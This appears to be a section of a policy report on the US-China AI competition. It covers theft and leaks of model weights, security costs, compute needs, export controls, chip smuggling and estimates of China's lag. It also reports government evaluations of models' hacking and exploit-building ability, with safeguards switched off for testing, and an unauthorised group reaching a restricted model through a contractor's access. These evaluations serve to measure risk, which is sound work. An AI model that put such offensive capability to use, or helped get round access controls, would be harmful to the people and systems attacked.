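The clearest espionage case involves Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied thousands of pages of the company's confidential documents in 2022 and 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. While employed at Google, Ding was also working with Chinese technology companies, including one he had founded. Google discovered the copying only in late 2023, months after most of it had happened. US prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The case shows how much a single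 employee can take, although Ding took plans for computing systems, not a trained model.

American AI companies also accuse one another of stealing secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok model before accepting a job at OpenAI. The following month xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had not shown misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend the complaint. The suits illustrate how hard it is to prove that a company used what a new employee knew.

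In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

Weights have also leaked without a break-in. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online shortly after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4. RAND counts one of the two leaked models, and arguably both, among the most capable of their time.

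The most serious case reported in 2026 involved Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model in April, on the day Anthropic began its limited release. The reported access is much less serious than theft of the model's weights, because Anthropic can cut it off.

### Whether every laboratory is already penetrated

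Some warnings go much further than these cases. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that all the American laboratories were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night. In April 2025 Harris and Harris called the laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (by the Chinese Communist Party) in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI. Insiders had told the pair that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights.

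In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Speakers also complained that the agencies did too little to protect private companies, according to *Мишень номер один — не Пентагон, а стартапы* (Antipov, 2026).

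A "penetrated" company could have an informer on its staff, an intruder in its email system or a thief with a copy of its weights. China has plausibly had an informer or an intruder in at least some of these companies, given their thousands of employees and the scale of Chinese hacking. The claim about weights needs stronger evidence than the public has seen. Andreessen presented his claim as an assumption, and the insiders who spoke to Harris and Harris are anonymous. The public cases cited in the Gladstone report include Ding's theft, a Chinese group's phishing emails to OpenAI employees, which OpenAI said it had blocked, and the theft of a Microsoft key, which hackers used to read customers' email. None of these cases involved a frontier model's weights.

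Chinese companies have collected Claude's answers through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. They would have little reason to do this if they had Claude's weights and the chips to run the model, because they could then produce as many answers as they liked, complete with the reasoning that Anthropic hides. The fake accounts therefore make a regular supply of weights to these companies unlikely, but don't rule out theft. Chinese intelligence could have stolen the weights without sharing them, perhaps to protect its source.

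The lack of a public case is also only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If p is the probability that somebody assigned to a theft beforehand, and d is the chance that a theft would have become public by now, then the probability after hearing nothing is:

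p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Somebody who started at 50% and thought that a theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public should lower their estimate only to 44%.

The two years covered by Aschenbrenner's prediction ended in June 2026 without public proof that he was right. Chinese developers stayed within months of the frontier, but published research, distillation and their own work could explain that without theft.

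### What Soviet atomic espionage saved

The best-known precedent is the Soviet theft of American atomic secrets. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that spies had saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway put the saving at one to two years in his 1994 book *Stalin and the Bomb*. On his estimate, the Soviet Union would otherwise have tested a bomb five to six years after the Americans, so espionage cut its delay by about a fifth to a third. The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the spies saved much time, because the programme's main constraint was its supply of uranium. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the programme,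 also distrusted the stolen information and had Soviet scientists check it.

Stolen AI research is much like the stolen bomb design. The thief still needs chips, data and an expensive training run, and can't be sure beforehand that the stolen method works. If stolen research shortened an eight-month delay by the same proportion as in the Soviet case, the follower would be about five to six and a half months behind. The comparison is rough because the Soviet Union had to build an entire industry, while China already has one.

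Stealing model weights differs from the Soviet theft of the atomic bomb design because the Soviet Union still had to build the bomb, whereas a copied weights file runs as is. Aschenbrenner instead compares stealing weights to Nazi Germany receiving an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. That comparison is closer, but it exaggerates what a thief with few chips could do, since the thief could run only a limited number of copies of the model. A better model may also replace the stolen one within months, while a bomb remains dangerous for decades.

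The early history of the atomic bomb also shows that even one research result can be worth keeping secret. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing their fission research, but most resisted. He eventually persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a reactor. Meanwhile, German physicists had concluded that it wouldn't and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians dispute how much this delayed the German project.

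### What tighter security costs

Strong security slows research. For the top two levels of security for research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bans on remote work, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Researchers couldn't move between the most sensitive compartments, although AI research often depends on combining ideas from different areas. The experts they consulted mostly accepted that these measures would be effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth the expense.

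Aschenbrenner argues that the United States would do better to work at 90% speed and keep its secrets than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. A 10% slowdown loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. If better security denied a rival three months' worth of private methods, the slowdown would cancel the benefit after two and a half years. A 30% slowdown would cancel it in ten months. On these assumptions, moderate measures look worthwhile, but the strictest ones are justified only if the secrets would save a rival much more than three months.

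An individual company has less reason to accept the delay, because it would also fall behind its American competitors. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that he suspected the company's leaders knew about the danger and didn't care. He thought they expected little punishment for poor security but feared losing the race, though he stressed that this was only a guess. Rules that applied to every American company would remove the disadvantage at home, but the companies would still lose speed relative to China.

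Security rules can also drive away the people a leader most needs. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier laboratories are Chinese nationals, which they consider a serious risk because Beijing can pressure people with relatives in China. But most such researchers stay in the United States, and excluding them would send some of them to Chinese companies. The United States made this mistake in 1950, when it withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket scientist whom it suspected of communist sympathies. He left for China in 1955 and became head of its missile programme.

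*US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) describes the same disagreement at a June 2026 hearing of the House's select committee on China. Witnesses said that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others warned against broad anti-China measures. Vetting people individually for the most sensitive jobs would exclude fewer talented people than barring a whole nationality. It would also cover employees such as Ding's American colleagues, whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or blackmail.

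Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a company is safe. Anthropic's first Risk Report under its new policy has about two pages on weight security, and another appendix is fully redacted. A company has good reason not to publish details of its defences, but without them readers can't check how good those defences are. Independent reviewers with confidential access could help. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request an external review of these reports.

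Secrecy can also stop employees from sharing information. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that laboratories were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. Stricter controls could make it easier to silence people who report poor security, so companies that adopt such controls also need a protected way for staff to raise concerns with the authorities.

Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of government secrecy, would limit these drawbacks by matching security to risk. Low-risk models would stay almost unregulated, while the most dangerous would have government-audited data centres and staff with security clearances. Companies could also protect weights more strictly than research, because they can restrict access to a weights file without much changing how most researchers work, whereas protecting everything researchers know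 would affect all of them.

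## What a rival still needs after it has the model

A rival that has stolen or downloaded a model's weights still needs enough chips to run many copies, more chips and researchers to keep the model up to date, and an organisation that can use what it produces. Some of these take years to build, even though copying the weights may take only days.

### From one copy to a million workers

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. Moonshot stores most of the parameters in 4 bits, or half a byte, each:

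2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The published file is about 1.56 terabytes, slightly larger than it would be if every parameter took 4 bits. The chips also need working memory for each conversation, and longer conversations need more. In practice, one copy needs at least twelve of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Even at twice the September rent of an H100, twelve H200s would cost about $80 an hour, which a small company or a criminal group could pay.

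Running a workforce of agents takes far more hardware. Mitre's example of a sudden shift in power was a model equivalent to a million expert programmers. K3 may not be that good, but we can use it to estimate how much hardware a million agents would need. In tests with vLLM, a program for running large models, K3 generated 118 tokens a second for each user on Nvidia's GB300 chips. The speed rose to 370 tokens a second when a smaller model guessed several tokens ahead for K3 to check.

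A model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses, which for K3 comes to 2.08 × 10¹¹. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple (8-bit) operations a second, but generating text leaves it waiting for data from memory much of the time. If it achieves 5% of its top speed, a million agents working at 118 tokens a second would need:

(10⁶ × 118 × 2.08 × 10¹¹) / (2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.05) ≈ 245,000 chips

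The 5% is an assumption. At 10% the estimate is about 123,000 chips, and at 2% it is about 614,000. The estimate also leaves out the computing that agents use to read documents and code, though agents would sometimes be idle while waiting for programs to finish.

Renting 245,000 H100s at the September rate of $3.28 an hour would cost $7 billion a year, or about $7,000 per agent. The cost per agent is a small fraction of a programmer's salary, and many governments could afford the total. A government under export controls would find it harder to get the chips.

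### The American lead in computing power

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents to compare different chips. The developers' figures below come from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The figure for China follows from a separate Epoch AI estimate that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up about a third of the country's total.

| User | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
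|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
| Meta's frontier laboratory | 1.0 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million |
| All of China | about 2 million |

The five American developers together had about three times as much computing power as all of China, where a dozen or so developers have to share the country's supply with all other users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher Chinese total of about 2.7 million, which includes capacity rented from Western cloud companies. On either figure, China could run a million copies of an agent like K3 with roughly a tenth of its computing power.

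The gap in computing power remained large in 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting China's own chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese developers also have less money. The six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

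A rival that had the weights would still need just as much computing to serve users. Serving users took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. Half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of that year was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly what Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

A rival also has to keep buying new chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The world's capacity for running agents grew even faster, 4.6-fold in the latest year, because agents depend heavily on memory and on connections between chips, which newer hardware has improved. A country left with older chips therefore falls behind faster in running agents than in raw computing power.

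### Home-made chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in computing power, Huawei's expected output equals 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Memory is the main bottleneck. A leading AI chip sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data quickly, but Chinese factories make little HBM. Huawei has coped by building two versions of its Ascend 950 chip. The 950PR probably uses slower, more plentiful memory and is meant for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data movement. The 950DT has the scarce HBM and is meant for tasks that need it, such as writing the answer, which requires fetching the model's weights repeatedly.

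Huawei's 950DT chip has only about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's four-year-old H100, but it compares much better on memory. At the $20,000 price Epoch AI assumes, it would move about as much data per dollar as Nvidia's far more powerful B300. Chinese chips are therefore more competitive at running a copied model than at training a new one. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of the chips in 2026, a quarter of them with smuggled memory.

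Much of Huawei's earlier production also depended on foreign parts. One teardown of its best 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory made by Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of such parts in 2026. If it then had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China supplied that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

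### Smuggled chips

The largest publicly known smuggling case involves servers made by the American company Supermicro. US prosecutors accuse several employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which sent many of them on to China. Altogether, alleged cases up to the end of 2025 involve nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate the total number of chips smuggled into China. One starts with the alleged cases, discounts those that may be false or may have failed, and scales up for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each probably sells. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling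 goes undetected. At the central estimate, smuggling increased China's computing power by about half.

Later evidence points towards the upper part of the range. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. OpenAI's whole fleet used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, though this total includes chips that arrived in 2026.

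That figure comes from SemiAnalysis' own data, which it sells, but public trade records broadly support it. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where it ships goods and China records where they were made, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears in China's figures and not in Taiwan's. The same trade category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China, but the servers shipped from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.

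### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use chips without bringing them into China. Data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia have bought Nvidia chips and rented them to Chinese developers. US rules generally allowed this until November 2026, as long as the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not use the chips for a prohibited purpose.

Smuggling and renting can overlap. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power to Chinese customers, and US authorities are investigating whether it also diverted chips to China. According to Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000.

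### The rules in force in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. The main rules are:

- The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) explains.
- Somewhat weaker chips, such as the H200, can go to China with a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review in January. Under conditions published by BIS, the buyer must screen remote users and an outside laboratory must test every shipment.
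- Companies with headquarters in China generally need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate, as BIS (2026) restated in guidance dated 31 May.
- Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply chips that they know will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to such companies, anywhere in the world.
- Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt.

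Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November rule, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts as about 16,000 units and the threshold equals about 750 H100s. By the estimate above, that many chips could run about 3,000 agents like K3. A Chinese company could still rent enough for ordinary business use, but not enough to train a frontier model. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading chips among them.

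Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Chinese companies may therefore keep some of their rented capacity until then. The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States, where, as Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies can legally build data centres and use them from abroad.

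More rules may follow the November one. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed tracking chips after they are sold and pressing the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

### Whether the controls bind

Prices are some of the best evidence that the controls make chips scarce in China. Smuggled Nvidia servers can sell there for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and buyers would not pay that much if they could easily get enough chips legally or from Huawei. Huawei also designed a chip around slower memory, probably because it could not get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

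Chinese developers describe the same shortage. At a conference hosted by Tsinghua University, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the top American developers within three to five years at less than 20%. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that one speaker thought even this might be "highly optimistic". Epoch AI notes that Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. People who want more state support or looser controls have a reason to stress the shortage, though companies may also play it down to attract customers and investors.

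The November rule seems to have had an effect within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. Z.ai already expected the new limits to delay its next large model.

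On the other hand, the controls have leaked badly, and Chinese companies kept producing strong models while the controls were in force. Distillation helped. CNAS points out that it uses American hardware to generate the training data, which saves China's own chips for other work. The controls seem to limit how much AI China can train and run without stopping it from getting a good model.

### Why stolen blueprints were not enough for weapons

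Military history is another reason to think that copying a technology is not enough. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2018/19), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli asked why China still had trouble matching the best American weapons after years of espionage. They argued that copying had become harder since the nineteenth century because weapons had become much more complex.

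Gilli and Gilli mainly compare a battleship with a fighter aircraft. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany, which already had strong steel and shipbuilding industries, built comparable ships within a few years. A modern stealth fighter needs engines, sensors, materials and millions of lines of software to work together under extreme conditions. Engineers learn how to achieve this through years of testing and failure, and much of what they learn is never written down, so a spy who steals the drawings won't get it. Gilli and Gilli judged that China's J-20 fighter still fell short of the American F-22, with engines among its main weaknesses.

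A weights file can be copied exactly, so a rival avoids the manufacturing step at which copied weapons often fail. Airbnb could customise Alibaba's Qwen without learning how Alibaba had trained it. Unlike a jet engine blueprint, a model can also help its new owner by writing software to run it, finding faults and explaining unfamiliar methods. MiniMax has said that its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

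Gilli and Gilli's argument holds up better for making the next model. The weights don't record which experiments failed or how the developer prepared its data. A capable model could help a rival rediscover these things, but each idea needs testing, and testing takes computing power, so recovering the know-how depends partly on having enough chips. Epoch AI expects American developers to be able to run more of the best models on their own research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing stayed the same.

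Chipmaking closely fits their argument. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Larger chips could make up for some of this, but they are more likely to contain defects, so more of SMIC's output would be unusable. Even a complete design for an Nvidia chip would not solve these problems. Huawei's software for running AI is also less mature than Nvidia's, so its customers get less of their chips' potential speed.

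Organisations also need to know how to use the model. An army that acquires one has to connect it to its own data, decide what it may do without approval, train people to check its work and protect it against malicious instructions. But the leader has to solve these problems too, and China may solve them first because it emphasises practical uses. A follower that solved them well could get more use from a slightly worse model than the leader gets from the best one.

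### Whether controls strengthen China in the long run

The main objection to export controls is that they lead a rival to develop alternatives to American chips. The chip shortage has already pushed Chinese developers towards efficient models, and Chan describes an aggressive effort to build nearly every part of the chip supply chain in China. Without controls, Chinese developers would probably buy more from Nvidia, leaving Huawei with fewer customers and less money to improve. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910Bs. If China eventually builds a competitive chip industry, the United States will have lost both the sales and the power to cut off supply.

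Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry regardless of American export restrictions. When the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. More American sales might therefore have slowed Huawei less than the objection assumes. They would also have given Chinese developers more computing power immediately, while Huawei's output is still less than 4% of Nvidia's. American developers can also adopt any efficient methods that Chinese companies publish.

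The reply is strongest for the next few years. Epoch AI thinks the gap in computing is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run. It expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times, which would cancel much of Huawei's gain. Huawei hopes to get round SMIC's limits by stacking layers of circuits, but the first Ascend chip built this way is not due until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked chips.

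## How far behind the followers are

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones, yet their best models usually trail by less than a year. Estimates published in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to ten months. They differ partly because researchers test different models on different tasks, and partly because they express the same gap in different ways.

### Points and months

Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index (ECI) because most benchmarks become too easy for the best models within one to three years, so no single test covers the whole race. It assumes that each model has one underlying ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then:

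1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes to the published results all at once, so it can compare two models that never took the same test. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two.

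In the September 2026 data from Epoch AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3, the best Chinese model listed, has 157.3. K3 was therefore about 5 points behind. The best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap in months was:

12 × 5.2 / 14 ≈ 4.4 months

The other method is to find when the leader first reached the follower's score. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scored 156.2, slightly less than K3. GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scored 158.6, slightly more. American developers passed K3's level between those dates, 4.4 to 5.3 months before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. This method gives the best single estimate, about five months, because converting points to months ignores the five weeks between the releases of Fable 5 and K3. Statistical error in K3's score could move the estimate by about two months in either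 direction.

When progress speeds up, a follower can fall further behind in points without falling further behind in months. Before reasoning models appeared, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, so a gap of 8 points amounted to 16 months of progress. At 14 points a year, the same gap amounts to seven months.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, but by only four months. Faster progress explains part of why the lag was shorter than the expected seven months. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best score rose 16.5 points a year, and at that rate 8 points equals a little under six months of progress.

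The rest comes from a lenient rule for catching up. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. On the ECI, K3 was also about 3% behind Fable 5, but GPT-4, released in March 2023, was only 22% behind. More than three years of progress looks small because the scale starts at an arbitrary point.

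### Long-run averages

Epoch AI measured how far China lagged behind the United States on each day from 2023 to about the end of 2025. It took the best Chinese model's ECI score that day and found the last date on which the best American model had scored no higher, ignoring differences of less than a point. The lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. American companies built every model at the frontier during this period.

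Epoch AI found a much shorter average lag for open-weight models, about three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from Meta's Llama models, which were open but American. Llama 3.1 scored 129.0 in July 2024, level with the GPT-4o that OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. Since then, the strongest open models have mostly been Chinese, so the lag for open models and the lag for Chinese models now largely measure the same thing.

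*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis, measures the lag on 17 benchmarks separately instead of combining them into an index. For each benchmark, it sets a series of target scores, usually five percentage points apart, and compares when closed and open models first reached them. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several targets in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. About 110 such measurements give a current lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot download. The lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

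The delay is similar for at least one unusual skill, reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best score on Epoch AI's test of this skill rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. In September 2026, open models trailed closed ones by about seven months.

### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier at its release in April. CAISI tested hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and weighted the fields equally. Its statistical method resembles Epoch AI's but uses individual tasks and gives them all the same slope.

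CAISI rates the models' abilities on a scale where each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro scored 800. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In CAISI's tests, V4-Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Results on four of the benchmarks suggest why the two assessments differ. The last column of the table compares the two models' odds of success, which is fairer than comparing percentages when one model scores close to 100%.

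| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5's advantage in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Yes | 81% | 74% | 1.5 times |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 96% | 90% | 2.7 times |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly private | 79% | 46% | 4.4 times |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | No | 78% | 44% | 4.5 times |

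V4-Pro stayed close on the public tests but fell well behind on the private ones. The two sets of tests cover different skills, so secrecy may not explain the whole difference. CAISI had reported similarly uneven results when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. That model scored 93% on a mathematics competition, slightly above GPT-5's 92%, but 40% on a set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5 scored 74%.

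Governments have measured hacking more carefully than any other AI skill. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short tasks. In a long attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks to test on.

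AISI also warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had greatly advanced the frontier in April. By August, GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview's success rate at building exploits. But in October, Epoch AI measured hacking ability with a dedicated version of its index and found that GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind.

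### Kimi K3 and the claim that the lead had gone

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 as the largest open-weight model yet. The company said K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance. Some of the coverage made much stronger claims about K3 than Moonshot did.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* appeared the next day and began, "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." Its main evidence came from Arena, a site where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text and cost 40% less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with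 U.S*.

Moonshot's own benchmark results for K3 were strong but selective. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 counted 35 of them in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

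The choice of index also made a large difference. On the index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scaling01 calculated that K3 was only about 1.5 months behind. K3 is strong at agent tasks and short programming problems, which make up 58% of that index. On the ECI, scaling01 put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months, or at 6.1 months by comparing the two countries' long-run trends. This estimate used a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3. Epoch AI's later figure of 157.3 still falls between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the range has not changed.

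In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion from benchmarks and early users' reports. He thought K3 was at least four months behind, and most likely six. He also thought Moonshot was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training, and cited AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that its pre-training was about eight months behind.

A week after the announcement, the British and American institutes published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its main benchmark was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets partial credit for crashing V8 and for gaining some control over its memory. The hardest step is running any code the attacker chooses.

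| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores. K3 built none of the 41 full exploits, which is unlikely to be bad luck, since a model capable of finishing 7% of such exploits would fail at all 41 only about one time in 20. K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, but the two best American models did so six and seven times.

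The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, whereas K3 helped with the attacks without modification. The results therefore compare what the models can do, and the gap in what an ordinary attacker can get from them is smaller. The Decoder suggests that K3 may be weaker because it learned partly from Claude's answers, and Claude normally refuses advanced hacking requests.

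K3 was about five months behind, so the lead had shrunk but not vanished. The confusion arose partly because people judged the race on the day of a major Chinese release, when the gap is smallest. The lag grows by a day for each day without a new Chinese record, and a strong release can then cut it by months at once. DeepSeek-R1 had caused similar excitement in January 2025, when the lag was unusually short.

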